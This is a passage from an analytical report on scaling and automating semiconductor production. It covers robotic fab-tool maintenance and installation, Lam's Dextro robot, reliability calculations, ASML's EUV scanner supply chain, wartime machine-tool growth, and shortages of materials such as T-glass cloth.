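| Remove parts | The technician lifts out worn rings and shields | Touch and reach |
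| Scrub | The technician rubs the metal walls with abrasive pads, wipes and alcohol, keeping off the ceramic | All three |
| Reassemble | The technician fits clean parts, checks the seals and closes the chamber | Touch and reach |
| Pump down and test for leaks | The pumps run for another 30 to 40 minutes or more. The pressure may then rise by at most 0.4 millitorr a minute | Judgement, if it leaks |
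| Plasma clean | The tool runs a cleaning plasma for about an hour and a half | None |
| Requalify | The tool processes test wafers, and the technician checks them for particles | Judgement, if the result is bad |

The steps that need no hands take about two and a half hours in Anquillare's account, so even a much faster worker would save only part of the downtime. Production fabs may also have to season the chamber. The state of the walls affects the plasma, so the first wafers after a clean can come out differently from later ones, a problem that *Simulated Covered Wafer Auto Clean (CWAC) to Eliminate First Wafer Effect* addresses. *Method of cleaning and conditioning plasma reaction chamber* (Outka and Richardson, 2002) describes filling the clean chamber with a conditioning gas and turning the gas into plasma before production restarts, which also wouldn't require any dexterity from a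 robot.

Some steps need touch only because people lack precision. Bailey gives the example of a thick ring that fits closely around the base holding the wafer and jams easily when a person lifts it. A robot with three hooks could lift the ring straight up.

Scrubbing is harder to simplify. The worker has to reach every part of the wall, press hard enough to remove the film, avoid the ceramic and decide when the surface is clean. Bailey writes that the result depends on the technician's skill, and that operators sometimes skip steps or improvise. The chamber may then fail its particle checks and need more maintenance.

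Seals are also difficult because an O-ring is soft and can twist or slip out of its groove, and a small scratch or a trapped fibre can make it leak. The leak limit in the table is about half a millionth of atmospheric pressure per minute. If a leak appears just after maintenance, Plasma-Therm's *How to resolve vacuum chamber issues* recommends paying special attention to the seals in any joint the technician took apart.

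Robots would at least make tool maintenance safer. NY Creates' *Cleanroom Tool Maintenance*, a procedure for an American research fab, involves hazardous-work permits, respirators and portable gas monitors. A fab without people could drop some of these precautions.

### Installing a tool

Maintenance is repetitive because chambers of the same model are nearly identical. Installation varies more because each tool has to fit a particular spot in a particular building. According to Deloitte, most fab tools arrive in tens of crates, and installing each tool takes specialist teams several weeks and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

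JE Dunn's *Closing the Loop* describes a first phase of work, before the tool arrives, in which builders prepare the pipes and cables in the sub-fab and under the raised floor. The crew then uncrates the tool, moves it across the cleanroom and sets it down level in its exact position. This takes strength and judgement because the load is heavy and fragile and there is little room to turn.

The next step is the hook-up, which involves about 50 connections per tool in a large fab. Fitters cut and bend metal tubing to run around whatever is already there, which takes reach and judgement. Swagelok, a maker of tube fittings, says this work requires a lot of labour and expertise. Tightening a fitting without damaging its sealing surface requires a sense of touch. Cables are hard for robots to handle because they change shape when moved. In an older fab, the crew may also have to make custom hardware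 and software to make the new tool work with equipment that lacks modern communication standards, according to Exyte.

The last stage is testing. A checklist from the UMD NanoCenter, a university laboratory, limits helium leaks from the pipework to a billionth of a cubic centimetre per second. At that rate, a cubic centimetre would take more than 30 years to escape. The installers also check that the pump turns the right way, align the wafer-loading robot, and count particles before and after it moves 1,000 wafers. Instruments do most of this work, and people are needed mainly when a test fails.

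With so many connections, even small error rates matter. If a robot made each connection correctly 99.9% of the time, about 5% of tools with 50 connections would have at least one fault, or roughly 100 tools in a fab with 2,000. At 99% per connection, almost 800 tools would have a fault. The leak tests would catch many of these faults, but a person or robot would still have to find and fix each one.

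### Robots already at work in fabs

The closest thing to a maintenance robot in use today is Dextro, which Lam Research, an American maker of etch tools, announced in December 2024. It is an ordinary industrial arm on a cart, with a reach of 85 centimetres and a payload of 5 kilograms. Workers guide the cart to a tool and dock it, and a technician or engineer then operates the arm remotely. Oitzman (2024), in *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*, reports that several advanced fabs have deployed it. It does three jobs:

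- It fits and compresses replaceable parts, more than twice as accurately as people do by hand.
- It tightens the bolts that seal the vacuum, a job that people get wrong up to 5% of the time.
- It cleans polymer off the side walls without anyone having to take the lower chamber apart.

The robot takes up to 30 minutes per job, including docking, while the same work typically takes two to four times as long by hand. One cart can serve up to 100 chambers if each needs servicing once a month. These figures come from Lam, which sells the robot.

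The 5% figure for bolts is probably a worst case, or includes errors too small to cause a leak. It can't be a typical error rate for each bolt, because a lid with 20 bolts would then have at least one badly tightened bolt 64% of the time.

A fab would probably need few of these robots, based on the figure for chambers. A hundred half-hour jobs would take one robot 50 hours, or about 7% of a month. The robot would be busier if each chamber needed several jobs. It would also sometimes have to wait for an operator or for a tool to come out of production, but the number of robots is still unlikely to be the limit.

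At launch, Dextro worked on only two series of Lam's own etch tools, and Lam planned to add others from 2025. Price (2024), in *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*, says Dextro also frees stuck wafers and changes bags of photoresist, but Lam's description doesn't include those jobs, and etch tools don't have photoresist bags.

The idea was also slow to reach fabs. Bailey first applied for a patent in 2005, and Lam owned the patent that followed, Bailey (2014), *Servicing a plasma processing system with a robot*. Dextro launched almost 20 years after the first application, though it is unclear how hard Lam was working on the idea for most of that time.

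Other robots in fabs mostly inspect equipment. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, uses Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to walk around pumps, motors and compressed-gas equipment, reading gauges and measuring temperatures (최, *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입*, 2026). The companies say two Spots in Singapore have covered nearly 900 kilometres and made more than 90,000 inspections since April 2026, with a 99% success rate (Evertiq, *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs*, 2026).

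That is about 400 inspections a day, which shows that robots can get around a crowded sub-fab for months. It is little evidence that they can do maintenance, because Spot doesn't have to touch the equipment. The 99% rate is also for missions, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026), and a robot can easily repeat a failed inspection round.

GlobalFoundries will start testing Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas, in early 2027. The companies describe this as the first humanoid trial by a chipmaker. They still have to find out which tasks suit Atlas and what it would need to do them safely, so useful results are unlikely until later that year. According to 金融界, Samsung's new robot team plans to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027, and put the first robots to work in 2028.

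Outside fabs, robots have become better at handling soft objects. Binder notes that AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Earlier robots struggled with cloth because its shape changes each time it is handled. Maintaining fab tools is harder than folding laundry because mistakes are more expensive and some of the work has to be done at arm's length inside a metal cylinder.

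Assembly is much easier for robots when they know where each part will be. UBTECH's automatic stations can drive screws because the factory holds each part in a fixed place, whereas robots in fabs were still struggling with screws in 2024. Few things on a building site stay in a fixed place. Robots there now mainly scan finished work, which is much easier than bending a pipe around a beam and sealing it.

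### Two hundred steps in a row

Suppose a maintenance job has 200 steps and a robot gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole job right is 0.999^200, or about 82%. If the robot gets each step right only 99% of the time, the chance falls to 13%. To succeed in 99% of jobs, it must get each step right 99.995% of the time.

A robot that can detect its mistakes does much better. Let *p* be the chance that a step works and *d* the share of failures that the robot detects in time to try once more. If the second try works as often as the first, the chance of getting *n* steps right is

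[*p*(1 + (1 − *p*)*d*)]^*n*

The table shows the result for 200 steps.

| Success per step | No retries | Detects half of failures | Detects 90% | Detects 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 36% | 80% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 82% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% | 99.98% |

A robot that fails one step in 100 but detects 90% of its failures completes almost as many jobs as one that fails one step in 1,000 and detects none. Developers could therefore gain as much from better sensors and checks as from better hands.

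The formula is too optimistic for two reasons. Errors often have a common cause, so a camera that misses a clip on the first try will probably miss it on the second. A robot also can't undo some mistakes, such as scratching a sealing surface.

On the other hand, a failed job may not take up much tool time. If a fab services each of its 2,000 tools once a month and 18% of the jobs fail, it has 360 failures a month. *Semiconductor Fab recovers more than 1,400 hours of process tool time*, by the pump maker Edwards, reports that a tool needs six to seven hours of extra maintenance after an unexpected failure in the vacuum or exhaust-treatment system. If each failed job took that long to fix, the fab would lose about 2,300 hours a month, or 0.16% of its total tool time. The effect on output would be larger if the failures hit the few tools that limit the whole fab, but it would still be tolerable.

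This assumes that the tests catch every failure before production restarts. A mistake that gets past them could ruin wafers for days.

### The case against humanoids in fabs

The Samsung engineer who made the cautious growth forecast discussed earlier expects humanoids to add little to chip production, partly because their mistakes could go undetected. If a robot's vision system confused two similar seals and the robot put the wrong one in a machine, the losses could be enormous. Fabs would therefore want at least months of testing to show that robots were much more reliable than people.

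The engineer also argues that humanoids would have little left to do, because purpose-built machines already move the wafers and are cleaner and more reliable than a general-purpose robot. Even perfect humanoids would raise output by less than 1%, through reduced scrap and improved yield (the share of chips that work).

The engineer also thinks technicians are easier to obtain than robots. Entry-level training can take as little as eight to ten weeks and a full qualification about two years, and AI could improve the teaching. American chipmakers may be unable to fill 39% of their technician jobs by 2030, according to an industry projection the engineer cites, but more money for training could fix that.

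A seal of the right size but the wrong rubber could pass the usual leak test and might then break down in the process gas weeks later. A barcode on each seal would prevent that error, but there are many others like it. Human technicians make them too, so robots would have to beat a human error rate that nobody seems to have published for a whole maintenance job.

The estimate of less than 1% is reasonable for fabs that already have enough technicians, because replacing a good technician with an equally good robot adds no output. But it removes the fab's need for a technician, which matters a lot if the aim is a chip industry that can grow without people.

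The argument about training also depends on how much the industry grows. If TSMC had to double its 24,404 technicians every year, it would need about 780,000 after five years and 25 million after ten. The world could probably train 780,000, especially if AI had freed many people from other jobs, but training 25 million would be far harder. The engineer's forecast covers only two or three years, and human technicians are indeed unlikely to be the main limit over that period.

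### Hands or control

Binder, who wasn't replying to the engineer, is more optimistic about robots. He argues that poor control has limited them more than poor hands have. Factory arms couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great cost. When people supplied the control, machines could do skilled work. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and others have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

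Dextro fits this argument well. It has a standard arm and a human operator, and if Lam's figures are right, it works faster and more accurately than a technician working by hand. Most earlier remote manipulators were worth using only where people couldn't go. But Lam chose three jobs that suit an arm and designed special attachments for them. The split hook is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its cable lets the wearer feel some of the resistance.

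Control is probably the main limit on robots handling bolts, rings and other rigid parts. O-rings and cables may also require better touch sensors, and joints behind other pipework may require thinner arms. Tesla's problems with Optimus' hands suggest that human-like hands, at least, are still hard to build well and make durable.

Binder also expects any AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate robots, since remote jobs already include real-time control and spatial reasoning. This seems likely for planning the work and interpreting camera images, but less certain for tasks that depend on touch, such as feeling a seal settle into its groove, which people learn by practice. An AI might need practice too, but once one robot had learned the task, developers could copy the skill to all the others.

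People could operate the robots in the meantime. If, as Lam says, half an hour of remote operation replaces one to two hours of manual work, each operator can do the work of two to four technicians. Operators could eventually work from another city, although someone still has to bring Dextro's cart to the tool. Their work could also produce training data, since developers already train robots on recordings of remote operation. Until an AI can operate the robots, the fab will still need human labour every day.

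### Redesigning the tools

Fabs could also avoid some of the difficult handwork by changing the equipment. Binder points out that current production methods require dexterity because people designed them for workers with hands. A robot doesn't need to grip a screwdriver, for example, if engineers can mount one directly on its arm.

Toolmakers have worked on such changes for at least 20 years. *Increased Etch Chamber Productivity through the Reduction of Unscheduled Wet Cleans* (Ames, 2006) describes a wafer that picks up loose particles as it passes through an etch tool, so nobody has to open the chamber to remove them. A later Lam patent, *Automated replacement of consumable parts using end effectors* (Genetti, McChesney and colleagues, 2019), covers replacing worn parts automatically. Another patent document, *Replacing chamber components in a vacuum environment*, describes swapping parts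 without letting air into the chamber.

*Ultra-low defect part process* explains that air leaves a film of water on the chamber walls, which the pumps then have to remove. If the chamber stays closed, there is no water to remove and no large seal to refit, so a robot that seldom has to open it doesn't need to be good at fitting O-rings.

Engineers could make scrubbing easier in a similar way. Technicians already send removable parts to a cleaning station elsewhere in the fab, but have to clean fixed walls in place. If removable panels covered more of the walls, a robot could swap the panels and another machine could clean them on a bench, with plenty of room and each panel in a known position.

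Simpler connections would help with installation. Chabot and Tarr, in *Method for installation of semiconductor fabrication tools*, propose standard modules that need one connection, instead of several, to the source of each gas or liquid. Off-site assembly would also help. According to Exyte, a workshop in Singapore made more than 1,000 modules in advance for one project in Malaysia.

Robots would benefit most if every toolmaker made compatible changes. Shim lists eight areas that need common standards, including robot-ready equipment, packaging for parts, and interfaces between robots and tools. Agreement may be slow even on simple matters. Talks between Samsung, SK hynix and Micron on shared robot chargers had produced no approved specification or schedule by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026). AI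 could draft the standards quickly, but rival companies would still have to accept them.

### How long redesign and testing would take

Fabs don't use a new part or machine in production until it has passed a series of tests. This process, called qualification, can take years even for a small change. Greene Tweed, which makes seals and other components, says one redesigned part went through two years of testing and field trials before a toolmaker approved it for new machines. The customer reported that it lasted up to four times as long as the old one. Fabs can learn how long a part lasts only by running it for a long time or by trusting a faster test that imitates the wear.

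Changing a maintenance procedure also takes effort, because the new procedure has to go through a formal change process across all tools of that type, and often across all of a company's fabs, according to Price. Robots have an advantage here because engineers can send the same new program to all of them, whereas people gradually develop slightly different habits. But a mistake in the program would also reach every fab, so companies would probably introduce new programs in stages.

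These delays can overlap because fabs can test many parts together. If one part takes two years to qualify, a hundred parts take less than 200. But testing everything at once makes it harder to tell which change caused a fault. AI could speed up the design work and the search for the causes of faults, but it couldn't make a seal age faster in normal use.

As a rough guess, engineers might take one year to redesign a tool for robots and two years to qualify it, so the first robot-ready tools would enter production after three years. If the number of tools then grew by 14% a year, the industry's projected rate for leading-edge capacity, robot-ready tools would make up almost half the total after five years of growth, ignoring retirements. The full eight years is close to the average answer in the Korean survey on automating maintenance. If the number of tools instead doubled every year, robot-ready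 tools would make up seven-eighths of the total after three years of growth, six years after the redesign began.

Robots that can work on existing tools, as Dextro does, could take over some jobs sooner. Fast growth would shorten the wait for robots to take over the rest, because the old tools would soon be a small minority. But fabs can grow that fast only if toolmakers can double their output each year, and toolmakers still build their machines in factories that depend on people.

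## The machines that make chipmaking machines

To double their output, the makers of chipmaking equipment would need bigger assembly halls, and their suppliers would need more machines to cut, grind, polish and measure parts. Many of these are machine tools, which are powered machines such as lathes, milling machines and grinders that shape metal and other hard materials. They make the gears in robots, the vacuum chambers of etch tools and most of the parts of other machine tools, so an autonomous sector would have to make machine tools before it could make much else for itself.

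### How a machine can make a better one

Machine tools have become more accurate over the generations, even though a lathe leaves its own errors in the parts it cuts, including parts for new lathes. In the 1770s, John Wilkinson's boring mill, which cut cylinders for James Watt's steam engines, worked to within about a millimetre. Good machine tools now work to within a few thousandths of a millimetre.

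One reason is that people can make a very flat surface without having a flat surface to copy. Suppose a worker rubs two rough plates together with abrasive paste between them, which engineers call lapping. The paste wears away the high points until the plates fit, but they may still be curved, because a bulge in one can fill a hollow in the other. A third plate solves the problem. The worker laps A against B, B against C and C against A, again and again. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the heights of the three plates above perfect flatness at matching points, then once every pair fits,

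*a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0 and *c* + *a* = 0

The only solution is that all three heights are zero, so all three plates are flat. In practice, the worker also has to turn the plates between rounds to remove twisted shapes that could still fit together.

Engineers can also use measurement to make a consistent machine more accurate than its parts. Suppose a lathe's slide moves 100.010 millimetres whenever it is set to move 100. If the error repeats to within a thousandth of a millimetre, engineers can measure it precisely with a laser, using the wavelength of light as a ruler, and program the controller to subtract it. The slide is then about ten times as accurate as the screw that drives it.

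Some makers of very precise machine tools still employ fitters who scrape sliding surfaces by hand. They use dye to find the high spots, then scrape off a few thousandths of a millimetre at a time. An automated factory would need robots that could do this, or machine designs that didn't require it.

### The American shortage of 1940 to 1942

When the United States began to rearm in 1940, its new arms factories all needed machine tools at once. The figures below are approximate, and some of the growth reflects higher prices and larger machines.

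| Year | American machine-tool output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | $200 million | |
| 1940 | $450 million | 2.3-fold |
| 1941 | $775 million | 1.7-fold |
| 1942 | $1,320 million | 1.7-fold |

Output rose more than sixfold in three years, doubling about every 13 months. That is faster growth than in most of the wartime cases Denain and Rivière collected for their robot forecasts.

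The government restricted exports and ranked orders by military importance. It also placed "pool orders", in which a public agency promised to buy tools before anyone knew which factory would use them. Toolmakers feared that if they expanded, they would be left with empty plants after the war, and the pool orders removed much of that risk. Toolmakers ran extra shifts, made fewer models, subcontracted parts and trained newcomers to do one or two operations each. Some makers of printing presses and textile machinery switched to machine tools.

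Even so, the machine tool shortage took about two and a half years to ease. It was obvious by the summer of 1940 and was still holding up arms factories in early 1942. By early 1943 new orders were falling, and output fell that year too. The shortage lasted so long because demand was growing as well, and because each new machine tool had to go either to an arms factory or to a toolmaker that could use it to make more.

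The machine tool industry doubled nearly every year while sending most of its output elsewhere, which is encouraging evidence for fast industrial growth. But it had hundreds of firms making fairly similar products, and other engineering firms could join in, neither of which is true of scanner production.

### One scanner, traced upstream

An EUV scanner fires a powerful laser at tiny droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Glass absorbs this light, so the scanner uses mirrors to direct it from the plasma to the mask and then to the wafer. The mask and wafer are held on platforms called stages, which have to stay aligned to within about a nanometre while moving at high speed.

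ASML assembles and tests the scanner, but suppliers provide about 80% of the bill of materials, according to the *Strategic report* in its 2025 annual report. About 900 firms supply parts and modules for its products, and many of the parts have only one source. The most important of these firms, according to a commentary on the annual report published by longform.social, is Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, the only supplier of optics for ASML's lithography machines.

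Suppliers publish few lead times for individual modules, so the times below are rough estimates. They assume an order doesn't have to queue, and they overlap because ASML orders the slowest parts first.

| Level | Main supplier | Main human skill | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete scanner | ASML, Netherlands | Aligning modules and tracing faults | 12–18 months, including parts |
| Laser | Trumpf, Germany | Assembling and aligning high-power optics | Several months |
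| Stages | ASML, with parts from VDL and other contractors | Precise assembly and calibration | Several months |
| Mirrors | Carl Zeiss SMT, Germany | Interpreting measurements and planning the next correction | Up to a year |
| Machines that polish and measure the mirrors | Zeiss, with specialist instrument makers | Designing and calibrating instruments made in very small numbers | One to two years |

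The mirrors need the most precision. Their shape must be correct to about a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of a silicon atom. Polishing machines bring a mirror close to the right shape, and a beam of ions knocks atoms off the areas that are still too high. Between rounds, an interferometer measures the surface by comparing light reflected from it with a reference beam.

Suppose each round removes 80% of the remaining error. An error of 100 nanometres then falls to 20, 4, 0.8, 0.16 and finally 0.03 nanometres after five rounds. The process can only correct errors that the interferometer can measure, so the measuring machine limits the mirror's quality, however good the polishing machine is. It may also limit the pace. If a round takes ten days, of which eight go into mounting the mirror, letting its temperature settle and measuring it, then polishing twice as fast saves only one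 day in ten. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why faster robots might not speed up mirror production much.

Slightly worse mirrors would let much less light through, because losses multiply from mirror to mirror. Each mirror absorbs roughly 40% of the light, according to an engineer at the chip-design software company Synopsys quoted in Semiconductor Engineering. After six mirrors, less than 5% is left. If each mirror reflected 65% instead of 60%, about 60% more light would get through, and the scanner could expose wafers faster whenever light was limiting its speed.

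To make more scanners, the industry has to expand these levels roughly in order. Zeiss can't polish many more mirrors until it has more machines to polish and measure them. If those machines take a year and a half, the mirrors a year and final assembly six months, the extra scanners would be ready about three years after the decision to expand. Spare capacity at any level would shorten the wait.

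### How many scanners ASML makes

ASML sold 86 new lithography systems in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure includes deep ultraviolet machines, which are simpler and far more numerous than EUV machines. ASML's *Financial performance* lists 44 EUV systems for the whole of 2024 and 48 for 2025. ASML counts a system when it recognises the sale, which can be months after shipping.

Four of the 48 were High-NA scanners, a newer type whose optics collect light over a wider range of angles and print finer patterns. The other 44 were standard low-NA scanners. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for low-NA scanners at around 65 for the year. It planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring the total to about 85 and then 110 a year.

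By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and even 2030. ASML was looking for ways to expand further, "especially in 2028 and beyond", which fits a lead time of about two years for large increases.

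A buyer who joined the queue now would therefore wait much longer than it takes to build a scanner. In July, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that orders for low-NA scanners nearly filled 2027, according to Statementdog's transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Paying other customers for their places would only move scanners from one fab to another.

### How long it takes to double the number of scanners

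The effect of a year's output depends on how many scanners are already in use. ASML had sold roughly 300 EUV scanners by the end of 2025, judging by its yearly sales. Another 65 in 2026 would bring the total to about 365. The table shows how long it would take to double that total, and then double it again, under different paths for ASML's output from 2027. It assumes that no scanners wear out.

| Output from 2027 | First doubling | Second doubling |
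|---|---|---|
| Stays at 65 a year | 5.6 years | 11.2 years |
| Jumps to 130 a year and stays there | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| Grows by 30% every year | 3.2 years | 2.9 years |
| Doubles every year | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |

A single doubling of output would halve both times. Steady growth of 30% is slightly slower at first and much faster later, as in the earlier example of 50 fabs. ASML has announced plans only through 2028, so the 30% path assumes it keeps expanding at the same pace after that.

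The planned output would enlarge the stock of scanners by about 23% in 2027 and 24% in 2028. That is well above the Samsung engineer's forecasts for leading-edge capacity, which were 14% a year without advanced AI and at most about 18% with it. Chip output won't necessarily grow as fast as the number of scanners, though. The number of wafers that the scanners can handle each year is

scanners × wafers exposed per hour × working hours ÷ EUV layers per wafer

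A scanner that exposes 230 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time makes about 1.6 million exposures a year, enough for 80,000 wafers with 20 EUV layers each. If the next generation of chips needs 25 layers, the same scanner can handle only 64,000. Fouquet said in the July call that makers of both processors and memory chips were using more lithography per wafer. Memory makers accounted for 49% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, though that figure covers all types of system.

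Faster scanners, however, reduce the need for new ones. The latest low-NA model handles 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the one before, and ASML can upgrade many older machines at customers' fabs. If half of the 365 scanners ran at 160 wafers an hour and were all upgraded to 230, the gain would equal about 55 new scanners, or ten months of scanner production at the 2026 rate. Demand for upgrades is strong. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports €3.3 billion of upgrade sales in the third quarter, although that figure probably includes routine servicing, which ASML normally reports together with upgrades.

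### The case for faster growth

ASML has already sped up a good deal. Its output of low-NA scanners will have risen by nearly half in a year, from 44 to about 65, if we ignore the difference between sales and shipments. In November 2024 it expected sales of €44 billion to €60 billion in 2030. It now expects €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, so it would reach the bottom of that range four years early.

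Factory space does not yet limit ASML's output either. According to Statementdog's summary of the July call, the planned increases rely on making better use of existing plants and need no new cleanrooms. ASML also began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026. If ASML had the staff or robots, extra shifts could raise output further wherever halls or test equipment stand idle at night.

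Some of the caution is financial, because the chip industry has always had booms and slumps. ASML asks its suppliers to prepare for steep growth while staying flexible enough to survive a downturn. A mirror maker that triples its capacity could lose a lot of money if orders then fall. Pool orders solved a similar problem in 1941, and governments or rich AI companies could make similar purchase commitments today. If scanner output then grew as quickly as American machine-tool output did from 1939 to 1942, it would pass 400 a year in 2029, and the number of scanners in use would double in just under two years.

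ASML also sometimes ships a system early and does part of the final testing at the customer's site. This frees factory space for the next machine, but somebody still has to do the tests.

Chipmakers could also use fewer EUV scanners. Many chips for robots don't need them, and even leading-edge fabs use deep ultraviolet light for most of their less demanding layers. A fab can print finer patterns with this older light by splitting a layer into several exposures, which is called multiple patterning. The best deep ultraviolet machines, immersion scanners, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Each exposes about 300 wafers an hour. If one EUV layer needed four immersion exposures, three immersion scanners could replace one EUV scanner, though the fab would need to do more etching and deposition.

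There are too few immersion scanners for that to be a useful reserve. ASML expects to ship only about 130 in 2026 and plans to expand their production in the same 30% steps. Even if fabs could spare all of them, they would replace only about 42 EUV scanners a year. Older processes are therefore better suited to chips that never needed EUV than to the accelerators that do.

### What could hold scanner output back

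All of this depends on suppliers expanding at the same time. ASML says in its annual report that it can grow only if its suppliers keep up. Money can help the slowest supplier hire and build, but if that supplier is the only source of a part, the part can't be bought elsewhere.

A second supplier would remove that risk. One would be easiest to find for frames, cables and pumps, and much harder to find for optics. A newcomer in optics would need its own measuring machines, years of practice in using them, and then ASML's approval, so expanding Zeiss is probably quicker. Nikon, a Japanese company with long experience of making lithography lenses, built experimental EUV scanners in the 2000s but never brought one to market. AI could help a newcomer with design and data analysis, especially if Zeiss shared its methods, but Zeiss has little reason to create a competitor.

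A shortage of skilled workers is another possible limit. Much of what experienced staff know is tacit, meaning they can do it but have never fully written it down. ASML says that engineers with the right expertise are scarce, that it usually can't hire them from other industries, and that its machines are becoming harder to learn. All this makes it difficult to copy the wartime method of splitting skilled jobs into simple ones.

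Yet the same report contains some evidence that newcomers can do the work too. In 2025, 52% of ASML's employees had been there for less than five years. The company has evidently absorbed many new people while raising output, though longer-serving employees may do the most difficult jobs.

The workforce figures also suggest where AI could help first. Of more than 44,000 employees, over 16,000 work in research and development and about 10,000 support customers, which includes servicing machines in fabs. The remaining 18,000 or so do everything else, from assembly to purchasing and accounts. An AI that could do all the thinking might free thousands of engineers, who already know the machines, to train for work on the factory floor. This would be a small-scale version of Binder's argument about freed workers, and more convincing for these engineers than for accountants.

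Testing is harder to speed up, at least for new designs. ASML spent almost ten years developing its High-NA scanner. By the end of 2025 customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on these machines, but ASML was still qualifying them for mass production. In July 2026 it announced that Intel was using one to make some of its processors. A scanner redesigned for robots to build would also need testing, although it could keep the same optics and light source and change only how the parts fit together.

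Even small improvements face this problem. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California are developing a laser that could be five to ten times as efficient as current ones. Jackson Williams, one of the researchers, told Semiconductor Engineering that chipmakers avoid risk and that any new laser would have to fit into existing scanners. A laser designed by AI would also have to go through qualification.

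Copying the existing scanner avoids most of that testing, so an all-out effort would probably start by building more of the same machines, with people doing the work they do now and AI guiding new workers. Production growth of 50% to 100% a year seems possible once the extra mirror-making machines are in place, but it is unlikely before 2029 because the plans for 2027 and 2028 already use much of the capacity that suppliers can add by then. These estimates are guesses based more on the wartime record than on anything ASML has announced.

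Automating the work would take longer than expanding it. Robots could start with packing, cleaning and moving modules, where mistakes do little damage, and then take on assembly jobs that the factory repeats on every scanner. At only 65 to 110 scanners a year, they would have few chances to practise the rarer jobs. Building and calibrating the mirror-measuring machines would probably be automated last, since Zeiss needs so few of them that each one is partly a new project.

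## Suppliers of wafers, chemicals and other materials

Even with enough scanners, a fab stops if it runs out of blank wafers, photoresist or any of dozens of gases and chemicals. Most of these materials cost little compared with the chips. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto makes more than 95% of the insulating film in the packages that hold computer processors. Its electronic materials business, which is mostly this film, had sales of ¥100.7 billion (about $640 million) in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). That is about 3% of the price of one large fab.

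### Why a cheap material can stop a fab

A $20 billion fab depreciated over five years costs its owner about $11 million a day, even when it is idle. Chipmakers would therefore pay almost any price for a missing gas or film, but suppliers can't make more of it straight away.

Purity is one reason fabs are slow to add suppliers. Fabs buy some gases at 99.999% purity, and two plants that follow the same recipe can leave different traces of metal in the product. A fab must therefore qualify each new source, and often each new plant of a supplier it already uses. The supplier sends samples, the fab makes test chips with them, and engineers compare the results with those from the old material. For tungsten hexafluoride, a gas discussed below, this takes 18 to 24 months, according to Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026), in *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint*. A fab has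 little reason to qualify a second supplier while supply is good.

Like ASML's suppliers, materials makers worry about a slump. Suppose a new plant takes two and a half years to build and qualify, and demand is doubling every year. To keep up, a supplier must start building now for 5.7 times today's demand. If demand then grows by only 50% a year, it will reach 2.8 times today's level, and about half the supplier's capacity will stand idle.

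Five companies make most of the world's large wafers. They began building new plants during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, but wafer shipments fell by about 14% in 2023.

### Glass cloth

A finished chip sits on a package substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the computer. Glass cloth stiffens the substrate. The most sought-after kind, T-glass, expands very little when the chip heats up, so large packages don't warp.

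The Japanese company Nittobo has over 90% of the world market for the glass cloth used in substrates for advanced chips (小島, 2026, *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり*). The cloth has been scarce for nearly three years, which has held back production of these chips. Nittobo sells it to makers of circuit-board material, several steps away from the chip designers, so it used to have no direct contact with the designers. During the shortage, Nvidia approached Nittobo directly.

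Nittobo had earlier enlarged its plants for 5G phone networks. 5G demand fell short of its forecast, which left spare capacity that the AI boom later used. Without that capacity, the shortage would have been worse.

Nittobo is now expanding quickly. In August 2026 it expected its T-glass capacity to triple between the year ending March 2026 and the year ending March 2029, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*. Its president said even this would not be enough. By November it planned to reach 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, according to Li (2026), *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*. The first plan doubles capacity every 1.9 years and the second every 2.2 years. Both are faster than ASML's planned growth of 30% a year, which would double output in 2.6 years.

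Competitors including Taiwan Glass and Nan Ya are also entering the market. They have to master the glass recipe, draw the glass into fine fibres and weave those into very thin cloth. DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) cautions that new capacity adds to usable supply only once enough of the cloth is good and customers have approved it. Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, expects the best grades to stay scarce through at least 2027.

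### Package film and substrates

Ajinomoto's film, called ABF, insulates the layers of copper wiring in a substrate from each other. AI chips need larger substrates with more layers, so demand for the film grows faster than the number of chips.

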